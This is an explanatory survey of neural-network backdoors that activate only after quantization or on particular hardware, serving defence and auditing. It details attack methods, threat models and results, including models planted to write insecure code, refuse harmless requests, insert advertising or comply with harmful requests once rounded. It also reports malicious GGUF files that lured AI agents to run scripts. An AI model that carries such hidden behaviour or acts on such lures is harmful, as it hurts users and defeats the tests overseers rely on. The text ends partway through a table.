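# Malicious model behaviour that appears only after quantization or small numerical changes: evidence, checks and defences

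## Why the model that was tested may not be the model that runs

A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually test and release a network with its weights in a fairly precise number format, but users often run something slightly different. They may quantize the weights, which means rounding them, so that the network fits on a cheaper machine. Or they may leave the weights alone but run the network on other hardware, or use a compiler that rearranges its arithmetic for speed.

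Quantization and small numerical changes have little effect on an ordinary model. They may lower its benchmark scores somewhat or alter its output far down the decimal places. Since 2021, however, security researchers have built models in which these changes switch on behaviour that the original tests never showed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now warns about this in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It notes that a quantized language model can be harmful even though the full-precision original appears benign. Full precision is the format in which a developer releases a model and usually tests it, commonly 32 or 16 bits per weight. The institute advises organisations that deploy quantized models to keep monitoring how they behave.

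### Weights, checkpoints and number formats

The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications policy agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores those weights. One model can have many checkpoints because developers save some partway through training and others after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

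These files are large. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, whose 16-bit file was 15,317 MiB. They also cannot usefully be read. An engineer can search an ordinary program's source code for a suspicious line, but Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may not be able to find vulnerabilities in a model's weights that way. Most of what we know about a model's safety therefore comes from running it and watching what it does, so it is important to test the version that will be used.

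Computers store a full-precision weight as a floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the rough size, and a fraction that supplies the digits. The 32-bit format, FP32, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*). This gives about seven decimal digits of precision. Most real numbers do not fit exactly, so even FP32 has to round them.

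The 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 divide their bits differently. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 but has only 7 fraction bits, so it covers about the same range as FP32 in much coarser steps. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so its steps are finer than BF16's, but it cannot hold a number above 65,504. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), a study of compressing Gemma 3, which Google released in BF16, left FP16 out of its comparison because the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs) overflowed the format.

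Below 16 bits, the number of available values drops quickly. An 8-bit code can represent 256 different values and a 4-bit code 16. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026), a study of models that write code, describes 4-bit as the most widely adopted precision for practical deployment. Sixteen values would be too few if all of a model's billions of weights had to share them, so quantizers divide the weights into small blocks and adjust the values to each block.

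### Rounding a block of weights

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives one description that covers the simplest methods in common use. The quantizer finds the largest absolute value among the weights in a block and uses it as the scale $s$. It divides every weight in the block by $s$, which brings them all between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest level $\alpha$ in a fixed list, and stores a short code for that level along with one copy of the scale for the block. When the model runs, software multiplies the level by the scale to get an approximate weight, $\hat{w} = s\,\alpha$.

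Suppose two blocks of four weights both have a largest weight of 0.8, and the allowed levels are multiples of 0.2. Dividing by 0.8 turns those levels into multiples of 0.25.

| Step | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.8, 0.23, 0.31, −0.52 | 0.8, 0.28, 0.45, −0.55 |
| Divide by 0.8 | 1, 0.2875, 0.3875, −0.65 | 1, 0.35, 0.5625, −0.6875 |
| Round to an allowed level | 1, 0.25, 0.5, −0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.5, −0.75 |
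| Multiply by 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, −0.6 |

The different blocks become identical even though no weight moves by more than 0.09, so it is impossible to tell from the result which block it came from.

Now suppose these four weights feed one unit of a network, all four inputs equal 1, and the right answer requires a total above 0.9. Block B gives 0.98 and passes, but Block A gives 0.82 and fails. Both round to the same quantized block, which gives 0.80 and fails. A tester who saw only Block B at full precision would record a pass, but users of the quantized copy would get Block A's behaviour. Full-precision models that behave differently can share one quantized version, which is the basic reason why tests of a full-precision model do not settle how its quantized version behaves.

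It is reasonable to ask why this did not worry people much sooner. The standard picture of rounding treats it as noise. Kurt sets it out for a quantizer with $b$ bits and evenly spaced levels covering the range from $-a$ to $a$. The gap between neighbouring levels is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{2a}{2^b - 1},$$

and the error on a typical weight is then about equally likely to fall anywhere within half a gap on either side. The errors average out to roughly zero, with variance $\Delta^2/12$, and each extra bit cuts that variance to about a quarter. The formula also shows why blocks help. In a small block, $a$ is the largest weight among a few dozen neighbours, where otherwise one unusually large weight would stretch the gaps for the entire matrix. The price is storage, because every block needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit to each weight; shared by 256 weights,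 it adds a sixteenth of a bit. There can be hardware limits as well: the model's dimensions and the available GPU code left *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* with only three usable block sizes, 64, 128 and 256.

Measurements on ordinary models are fairly consistent with treating quantization as noise. The smallest 3-bit version in Kurt's comparison was 77% smaller than the 16-bit original and averaged 65.49 over five benchmarks, compared with 69.47 for the original. A slightly larger 3-bit version, 73% smaller than the original, averaged 68.78. Someone who looks only at scores like these will correctly conclude that quantization slightly reduces quality.

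Treating rounding errors as noise assumes that they are unrelated to the behaviour in question. That holds when nobody chose the weights with rounding in mind, but an attacker can choose weights so that many small errors, each within the normal limits, together change what the model does. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after a standard 8-bit quantization. General benchmark scores would have shown little sign of this change.

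Testing one quantized version does not show how the others will behave either. Quantization methods differ in their levels, their block sizes and how they calculate the scale, so one checkpoint can produce a dozen quantized models with somewhat different weights.

### Who does the rounding

Who makes a quantized model varies with the quantization method, and this strongly affects whether anyone can compare it with the original.

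The recipe in the example above is simple rounding, also called zero-shot quantization. LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 all use it, and according to Egashira and colleagues they differ only in their lists of allowed levels. LLM.int8() uses 8 bits and the other two use 4. NF4 places its levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Simple rounding takes little compute and is built into popular software libraries, so users typically download the full-precision checkpoint and quantize it themselves, often as the model loads. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* applied NF4 this way, inside the program that served the model. A deployer who does the same has the full-precision file, but the quantized model may exist only in memory, with no quantized file to inspect.

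GPTQ and AWQ are more elaborate rounding methods that use calibration data, a set of ordinary inputs that show which weights matter most in use. GPTQ goes through the network layer by layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a search for quantized weights $\hat{W}$ that keep $\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$ small, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $X$ the calibration inputs that reach it. The aim is to preserve the layer's output, so an individual weight may end up further from its original value if that helps to cancel an error elsewhere. AWQ measures which channels of a layer carry large activations and rescales the weights on those channels before rounding to reduce their rounding error.

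All this takes more computing, so usually one party quantizes a model once and distributes the checkpoint for others to download. Researchers also use these checkpoints. When ready-quantized versions were available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, *Quantize with Confidence?* used them, and it quantized the remaining models locally.

GGUF is the format that matters most for models on personal computers. It is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary hardware, and it covers several quantization methods that do not fall neatly on either side of the line between simple rounding and calibration. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, sort them into three types:

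- The oldest methods, 0-quants and 1-quants, are simple rounding. In the format named Q4_0, each block of 32 weights shares one scale and each weight becomes an integer from −8 to 7. Q4_1 also stores an offset $m$, so that a weight comes back as $\hat{w} = sq + m$ with $q$ between 0 and 15, which suits blocks whose weights are not centred on zero.
- The k-quants group weights into super-blocks of 256, with a scale for each smaller sub-block and in some formats an offset. They search for the scales and offsets that make the rounding error small, giving some weights more importance than others, and then quantize the scales as well. They need no calibration data.
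- The i-quants do use calibration data, to keep the quantized model's activations close to the original's.

Egashira and colleagues judged k-quants to be the most widely used of these. In 2025 they counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face and over 100 million downloads through popular tools. A third party, often a volunteer, usually converts the model and uploads the result under a name close to the original's. That person can be honest and still pass on a harmful model, because correctly converting a manipulated checkpoint produces the model the manipulator intended. The end user may never have seen the full-precision checkpoint, and any test results that came with the model probably describe the original release.

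### Backdoors and what sets them off

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that stays hidden until a particular condition is met. In the classic kind, the condition is a trigger in the input, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the attacker chose. They add in their glossary that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model would misbehave often enough for users to notice.

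Classic backdoors are hard to find, but the model being tested will misbehave if the tester hits on the trigger, and there are methods for searching for it. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is activated by quantization and, as Seo, Park and Park (2026) describe it in *ReQOR*, needs no separate input trigger. Ordinary prompts can bring out the planted behaviour once the weights have been rounded, but a tester could try any number of prompts on the full-precision model without finding it. The behaviours that Seo and colleagues consider are inserting attacker-chosen content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses.

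The activating condition can also be the platform, meaning the hardware or software on which the weights run. Published examples differ in whether they also need a particular input. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose planted behaviour depends on the platform alone, with no special prompt. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) manipulated image classifiers so that they go wrong only on the chosen hardware, and only on images the attacker selected in advance. Chen and colleagues' backdoor needed both a compiler and an input trigger, which had no effect until the compiler had processed the model. So a tester who uses the right platform may still miss such a backdoor without the right input.

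### Three ways for the running model to differ

Computer security has an old term for this weakness, the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a program verifies that a file is safe, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it. Loose and colleagues apply the term to models, where the check is an audit and the use is the live service. The gap is much longer for a model, and can include conversion to another format, a move to different machines, and every hour that the service stays up.

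A model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment in three ways: rounding changes the weights, the same weights compute differently on another platform, or someone alters the stored weights after release. These cases should be kept separate because they require different things of an attacker and can be detected at different points. For example, even a careful comparison of a quantized model with its original does not show how either will behave on the production hardware if it is done only on an auditor's own machine.

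When an attack relies on rounding to change the weights, the attacker needs control of the full-precision checkpoint before its release and enough computing power to fine-tune it. Egashira and colleagues assume that the attacker can study the quantization software but cannot modify it, and cannot control whether a user quantizes the model or which method they use. Such an attacker would naturally target the popular methods, upload the checkpoint to a public site and wait for users to quantize it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, instead planted a backdoor through the quantization step alone. Their attack requires control over the person or system that quantizes the model, and the source model contains no backdoor.

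In both versions, an auditor can examine the quantized model as soon as it exists, normally before anyone uses it. Tests of the source checkpoint come too early. If quantization happens at loading, the auditor has to test the model loaded with the same settings as the live service. An auditor who also has the full-precision checkpoint can compare the two. Seo and colleagues realistically assume that this auditor has little else beyond a small set of ordinary inputs, with no clean copy known to be trustworthy and no knowledge of whether there is a backdoor or what it would do.

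The same weights can give different results because floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, and hardware and compilers do the steps in different orders. As Möller and colleagues describe it, the output depends on the hardware $h$ as well as the input $x$, so a set of weights $\theta$ defines a family of nearly identical functions $f_\theta(x; h)$ rather than a single function. To exploit the differences, an attacker must again control the weights before the victim deploys them, and must also know something about where they will run. In Loose and colleagues' scenario, the attacker can write to the place from which the victim gets the model, and has access to a copy of the target platform and at least one other platform for contrast. Möller and colleagues imagine a victim who develops on small devices and serves from larger ones, and an attacker who knows this. The attacker does not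 need to control the compiler, since Chen and colleagues used official, unmodified ones.

An auditor cannot tell from the model file whether the platform changes the model's behaviour. The checkpoint is the same on the developer's server and the production machine, so its checksum, a short fingerprint used to confirm that two files are identical, will match. Only outputs from the live service's inference stack (its hardware, drivers, libraries, compiler and settings) can show whether the platform matters, so meaningful testing cannot begin until that stack, or a faithful copy of it, is available. Testing elsewhere may even mislead. An engineer who investigates a complaint by rerunning the input on a development machine could get the correct answer and close the case.

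An attacker can alter stored weights after release without having helped make the model, so the developer, the checkpoint and the original audit may all be sound. The attacker needs access to wherever the weights are kept. They could replace a file on a poorly protected server, but a fresh checksum would expose the change if someone had kept a trustworthy record of the old one. Changes in memory are harder to notice. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) changed single bits of models held on a graphics processor by using Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs neighbouring rows. Their attacker runs ordinary user-level code on the same processor as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers share hardware, and must get the victim's data into the same bank of memory.

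Lin and colleagues also assumed that the machine's error-correcting memory, ECC, was off. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, reported in an August advisory that ECC stopped the earlier attacks on graphics memory, but that a newer one, GPUThor, flips several bits together and can overwhelm it. Lin and colleagues demonstrated a collapse in accuracy, which operators would probably notice, but also cited other researchers who have used bit flips to plant backdoors. An audit before deployment cannot catch such changes, because the weights are still correct at that point. An auditor has to compare the copy in use with a known good record repeatedly while the service runs.

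## What published quantization attacks have shown

Researchers first built quantization-conditioned backdoors in image classifiers, and three groups published such attacks in 2021. Attacks on language models followed in 2024, and by 2026 published attacks covered most popular quantization formats.

### Image classifiers

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes a plausible scenario in which a public repository checks a model for backdoors. A developer then downloads the model, compresses it to fit on a phone, confirms that it is still accurate and ships it, relying on the repository for security. Tian and colleagues built backdoors that did nothing in the original model but became active after compression by either 8-bit quantization or pruning (deleting weights that contribute little). After compression, the attack success rate (the share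 of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs) was above 90% in most settings, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. They advised deployers to run security tests on the compressed model.

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, tried several kinds of damage and compared each with what quantization does to a clean model. They used four standard networks and two collections of small photographs: CIFAR10, which has ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. In one experiment they made models that became useless once quantized. In another, the quantized model obeyed a trigger, a white square in the corner of the image, that had little effect at full precision. These are the results for one network, ResNet18, on CIFAR10:

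| Measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a clean model | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy of a model made to fail | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Trigger success, ordinary backdoor | 98.3% | 97.5% | 34.9% |
| Trigger success, quantization-conditioned backdoor | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

For this network, 8-bit rounding normally causes no measurable loss of accuracy. The manipulated model performed as well as the normal one at full precision, but its accuracy fell to 10% after rounding, the same as random guessing among ten categories. To check whether a drop this large could happen by accident, Hong and colleagues added random noise to 40 copies of another network before quantizing them. Rounding lowered their accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points at worst.

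An attacker can also confine the damage to one category. A manipulated ResNet18 recognised 98.9% of the images in the chosen category at full precision and none at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine categories stayed at about 92%. A narrower version, which targeted a single image, made the 8-bit ResNet18 misclassify it in nine of ten attempts and left overall accuracy unchanged. A deployer who compares accuracy before and after quantization would notice the failure on a whole category but not on a single image.

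Some of the attacks failed. The backdoor in the VGG16 network was no stronger at 8 bits than at full precision (about 30% success on CIFAR10) and only became reliable at 4 bits. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, resisted the single-image attack at 8 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, a clean MobileNetV2 dropped to 2.0% accuracy at 4 bits and a manipulated one to 1.6%, so the attack could do little further damage. Attacks prepared for quantization with one scale per layer also failed when the user chose one scale per channel, although attacks prepared for one scale per channel did work when the user chose one per layer.

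Retraining a whole network on a small part of its original data removed the planted behaviour, but retraining only the last layer, as people often do to adapt a downloaded network, did not. A network adapted this way scored about 74% on its new task at full precision and 20–24% once quantized. An attacker can sometimes succeed without full control of the checkpoint. Hong and colleagues also simulated federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model by sending in updates. When the attacker controlled 5 of 100 participants, backdoor success in the 4-bit version of the shared model rose from 20% to 81%.

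At least one later paper, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), replicates the backdoor experiment on Tiny ImageNet and includes a control model with an ordinary backdoor. At 8 bits, both models had attack success rates above 90%.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked models through quantization tools that companies use. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices, which was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020. They attacked three networks on each of three image datasets. In all nine cases, the trigger worked about 1% of the time or less at full precision, and between 98.8% and 100% after TensorFlow Lite had converted the model to 8 bits. Measuring ordinary accuracy did not expose the backdoor, because each backdoored 8-bit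 model scored within a quarter of a percentage point of a clean 8-bit model.

Ma and colleagues reported the problem to Google, whose TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software would not fix it, because the weakness comes from quantizing a finished model rather than from a bug in one program. Standard backdoor detectors were also unreliable after conversion. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, flagged only four of the nine quantized models. Two other detectors missed the backdoor in quantized models because they were designed for full-precision ones.

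### What the attacks have in common

The three groups used different methods, but their attacks all depend on the fact that full-precision models that behave differently can round to the same quantized model, as in the earlier worked example. If the quantized model is harmful, an attacker can look for a benign full-precision model that rounds to it and publish the benign one. Anyone who tests the published model at full precision will correctly find that it behaves well.

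A benign version of the model may not exist. Each weight can move only a short distance before it rounds to a different level, and these small changes together must be enough to hide the behaviour. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether they are enough for a particular model, format and behaviour. In an image classifier, the hidden behaviour is usually one wrong label. It was less obvious that such small changes could also hide, for example, a tendency to write insecure code in a model with billions of weights.

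### The first results on language models

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can be made to behave maliciously only after quantization. The image backdoors had required both a quantized model and an image containing a trigger, but these language models required only quantization. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies this as what changed when the threat extended to language models.

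They attacked three sizes of StarCoder, a family of models for writing code, along with two small general-purpose models, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Gemma-2b from Google. Each manipulated checkpoint was meant to misbehave in LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 alike, so the attacker would not have to guess which of the three a user would pick. They measured three behaviours:

- For insecure code, they gave the models programming tasks that invite four known types of Python vulnerability. A static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, then counted the completions in which it found no vulnerability.
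- For needless refusals, they gave the models 1,500 ordinary instructions and had GPT-4 judge how often a model declined and offered some plausible reason.
- For inserted content, they counted how many of 1,500 answers mentioned McDonald's.

The table gives the percentages. The last row is from a separate test on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model that had already been through safety training.

| Measure and model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
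|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Secure code, StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Secure code, StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Secure code, Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Refusals, Gemma-2b | 0.20 | 0.73 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |
| McDonald's, Phi-2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
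| McDonald's, Gemma-2b | 0 | 0.13 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| McDonald's, Phi-3-mini | 0.07 | 0.27 | 72.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |

At full precision, three of the four code-writing models wrote more secure code after the attack than before it. Phi-2's share of secure code rose from 78.2% to 98.0%. A developer comparing checkpoints for security might well prefer the manipulated one, but would get secure code only 18.5% of the time after loading it in 8 bits.

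Scores on general benchmarks changed much less. When Egashira and colleagues quantized the attacked Phi-2 to 8 bits, its score on HumanEval, which tests programming ability, fell from 48.7 to 43.6, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.8 to 51.1. Some scores fell further. In FP4, Phi-3-mini lost almost nine points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But a tester who expects quantization to lower scores by a few points would have little reason to suspect an attack from results like these.

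These experiments have weaker controls than those on image classifiers. For refusals and inserted content, Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a version of each base model on the same harmless data, and it behaved normally. But they ran their comparison models only at full precision, so their main results do not include a quantized clean model. Part of the fall in secure code could in principle be ordinary quantization damage.

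I doubt that rounding damage explains much of it. It seems unlikely to make a model mention McDonald's in three quarters of its answers. Two side experiments also count against this explanation for insecure code. On StarCoder-1b, ordinary fine-tuning that made the full-precision model secure again, without trying to preserve the harmful quantized version, left no such gap between the full-precision and quantized models. On Phi-2, adding a suitable amount of random noise to the weights before rounding made the 8-bit model write secure code again, so 8-bit precision alone cannot have been the problem.

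The secure-code percentages come from test tasks that matched the four vulnerability types the researchers had used in fine-tuning. A score of 18.5% means that the model usually writes insecure code when a task gives it an opportunity to introduce one of those vulnerabilities. It does not measure what share of all the code the model writes would be insecure.

### GGUF, and then the calibrated formats

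The 2024 experiments covered only simple rounding, not GPTQ, AWQ or the k-quants that many people run on their own computers. There was some reason to hope that these methods would be safer. A k-quant fits its scale and offset to a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. An attacker therefore can't work out exactly which changes will leave the quantized model the same.

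Egashira and colleagues showed in their 2025 GGUF study that this complexity was not enough to protect users. An attacker needs only changes that will probably leave most of the rounded weights the same. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, with the same three behaviours and nine k-quant formats. The results below are for Llama, with a separate checkpoint for each format and behaviour. The original model scored 71.5% for secure code at full precision, refused 0.7% of requests and mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers.

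| Format | Secure code, full precision → quantized | Refusals, full precision → quantized | McDonald's, full precision → quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 100.0% → 19.9% | 1.5% → 29.3% | 0.7% → 48.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 100.0% → 13.5% | 1.7% → 25.3% | 0.6% → 78.1% |
| Q4_K_M | 99.9% → 20.0% | 1.4% → 24.2% | 0.6% → 86.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 99.7% → 17.9% | 1.5% → 21.7% | 0.7% → 84.6% |
| Q6_K | 100.0% → 19.0% | 1.6% → 25.9% | 0.7% → 80.5% |

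The digit in each name is the approximate number of bits per weight. The 6-bit results are about as bad as the 4-bit ones, even though finer rounding leaves an attacker less room. At 2 bits the model was visibly worse at everything, with MMLU falling from 65.7 to 53.0 in the insecure-code experiment, so a user might reject it for poor performance. At 4 bits and above, MMLU fell by about one point at most.

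An attacker does not have to know which k-quant a volunteer will produce. Egashira and colleagues also made checkpoints meant to misbehave in all nine formats. The effect was less even across formats, with rates of secure code ranging from 11.3% to 44.4% and mentions of McDonald's from 23.9% to 85.9%. The largest gaps between the source checkpoint and its quantized versions were still 88.7 percentage points for secure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals, about as wide as with the single-format checkpoints. Agreement among several popular k-quants is therefore no evidence that the source checkpoint is sound.

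They then tested whether the attack could weaken safety training by measuring how often four instruction-tuned models complied with harmful requests. The models came from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families and had between one and three billion weights. The original models complied 6% to 20% of the time. At full precision, the manipulated models complied 0% to 14.7% of the time, and both manipulated Llama models complied less often than their originals. As 4-bit k-quants, the manipulated models complied 75.0% to 93.7% of the time.

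Results outside GGUF were mixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same approach worked almost as well for insecure code under HQQ, which also needs no calibration data, as it did under GGUF. The share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% under HQQ, but only from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ. The advertising behaviour appeared in just 1.3% of answers under HQQ and 1.1% under GPTQ, compared with 40.2% under GGUF. So in 2025 a deployer could still reasonably think that GPTQ offered some protection, at least against certain behaviours.

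*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that work consistently against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's i-quants. The attacks exploit outliers, which are weights far larger than their neighbours. In many quantizers, one very large weight widens the spacing between a block's levels so much that the ordinary weights around it all round to zero. An attacker who can predict which weights this will affect can prepare a model that behaves badly only after those weights become zero. The paper reports high success rates in three attack scenarios and on several language models, including with quantization methods that had defeated earlier attacks.

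The earlier attacks had to change the full-precision weights while keeping the quantized weights nearly the same, so a quantizer whose results were hard to predict was an obstacle. The new attack instead relies on outliers, which cause a large, predictable change in many quantizers at once. A deployer who moved from NF4 to AWQ for security after reading the 2024 results would have gained little.

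Two other papers suggest that the attacks are still improving. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) reports a more effective way of producing models that misbehave after quantization. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) describes models that lose their safety training when quantized, even if someone has first fine-tuned the checkpoint for another purpose. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data therefore cannot assume that it has removed the attack, even though retraining did so for Hong and colleagues' image classifiers.

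### How far the results carry

The largest model in the 2024 and 2025 experiments had about eight billion weights. Egashira and colleagues did not try models with 70 billion because they lacked the computing power. Such attacks may be harder on very large models, but there is no sign of this in the sizes they tested. The smallest gap in secure code between full precision and any quantized version was 53 percentage points for StarCoder-1b, 75 for StarCoder-3b and 58 for StarCoder-7b. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 80, with a separate checkpoint for each format. Other properties of a model seem to matter more than its size, and Egashira and colleagues linked some of the difference between models to how their weights are distributed. Computing time is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, because the step that made StarCoder-1b look benign again took under an hour and a half.

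The behaviours chosen may make the danger look both greater and smaller than it is. Constant advertising and frequent refusals are easy to count, which suits research, but they are also easy to notice. If a quantized model refuses 22% of ordinary requests, the chance that it answers twenty in a row is $0.78^{20}$, or about 0.7%, so anyone who tried it for a few minutes would notice a problem. Insecure code is harder to spot because a flawed program usually runs, and testers see compliance with harmful requests only if they make some.

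A real attacker would probably want something rarer, such as one false answer on one subject. Hong and colleagues achieved the equivalent with single images, and nearly all the image backdoors did not activate on ordinary pictures, even after quantization. The main language-model experiments did not test such selective behaviour. They show that quantization can trigger a broad behaviour, and it would be unwise to assume that it cannot trigger a narrow one.

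An attack also depends on people choosing the manipulated checkpoint, and these percentages don't measure how likely that is. Hugging Face has more than three million public model repositories, and most users go to a small number of well-known publishers. An attacker would have to make the checkpoint popular or get it distributed by someone whose models are already popular. The improved full-precision security scores might attract users, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

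### Use outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a quantization-conditioned backdoor against real users. The results above all come from researchers who built the models themselves.

Attackers already distribute malicious quantized models, though by simpler means. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker added a Windows trojan, which gives an outsider remote control of the machine, to the end of the model file. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text in a GGUF file that determines how the software formats each prompt for the model, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Düzgün's title counts every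 download as a victim, which probably overstates the harm, since some people download a file without running it.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, adds that two of the five repositories contained the trojan, while the other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. By 29 November 2026 Hugging Face had disabled all five. One of the files was still available from Ollama, a popular program and library for running models locally, and its page there showed 173 downloads.

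None of this involved rounding. The attackers put their payload in parts of the file that a scanner can read, and Düzgün found it there. A quantization-conditioned backdoor consists only of the values of the weights, so a scanner would find no trojan, suspicious text or stray data in the file. The case does show that people will run GGUF files from unfamiliar accounts, and that a malicious file can remain available on one site after another has removed it.

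The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that no such models are in circulation, because few people are in a position to find one. Someone whose quantized model writes insecure code will probably blame the quantization, and in 2024 Egashira and colleagues wrote that thorough testing of quantized models was entirely absent from the popular sharing sites. The lack of cases may be mostly because an attacker who can simply attach a trojan has little need for a method that takes fine-tuning and expertise.

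## Recording what will be deployed and where it came from

A label such as "Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit" describes many different models. One checkpoint can become a dozen quantized versions, and each may run with different prompt formatting on different software. Before testing, a deployer should record exactly which files, programs and settings will be deployed. Without this record, nobody can show later that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests.

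### What to record

| Item | What to write down | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Source checkpoint | Publisher, repository, exact revision, checksum of every file | It is the baseline for any comparison, and most published quantization attacks start there |
| Quantized file | Exact format, block size, layers left unrounded, checksum | Versions made from one checkpoint can behave differently |
| Quantizer | Program, version and options | Nobody can repeat the conversion without them |
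| Calibration data | The inputs themselves, in order | GPTQ, AWQ and i-quants use them to decide how to round |
| Adapters | Files, checksums, and whether someone merged them before quantization | They change what the model computes |
| Chat template | Full text and checksum | It can add instructions to any prompt |
| Inference stack | Hardware, drivers, libraries and compiler, with versions | Identical files can behave differently on two machines |
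| Settings | System prompt, sampling settings, output limit, number formats used while running | They change the output even when the weights stay the same |

The exact quantization format matters even for an ordinary model. Kurt gave two quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same school maths problems. Under a lenient scoring rule, the Q4_K_M version scored 77.4% and the Q5_0 version 79.1%. Under a strict rule about answer layout, they scored 14.5% and 37.7%. The gap under the strict rule would matter to anyone whose software reads the answers automatically.

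Some publishers already give much of this information. *Soro* (2026), which describes a language model for Tajik, names the library used for rounding, the 8-bit format and the one layer the developers did not round, and notes that the method needs no calibration data. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the page for a third-party quantized model, also gives the block size (128 weights), the default sampling settings and the number format of the cache that stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation.

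Adapters are easy to forget. An adapter is a small file of changes trained for a particular task and added to a base model. If a developer merges it into the checkpoint before quantization, the quantizer rounds the combined weights. If the developer instead loads it on top of an already quantized base model, the adapter stays unrounded. The same two files can therefore produce two different models, and an audit of one does not cover the other.

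Chat templates can change after a model's release, so two deployers with identical weights could still send the model different text. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the website of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, recommends using only copies of Kimi K2 with templates newer than a particular revision.

Changing the number format of even a small part of a model can change its output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested a Qwen model that always chose the most likely next word, with no random sampling. Converting only the final layer from BF16 to an 8-bit format left just 7% of the model's answers to 100 maths problems exactly the same.

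If the serving program quantizes the model as it loads, the deployer can either save the quantized model to a file and serve that file, or keep the program's version and options fixed and test the model after loading.

### Who makes the quantized file

A deployer can download a quantized file from the model's developer, download one from somebody else, or make one.

| Route | Whom the deployer has to trust | What the deployer can reproduce |
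|---|---|---|
| Developer's quantized file | The developer and the download site | The conversion, if the developer also publishes the source checkpoint, quantizer settings and any calibration data |
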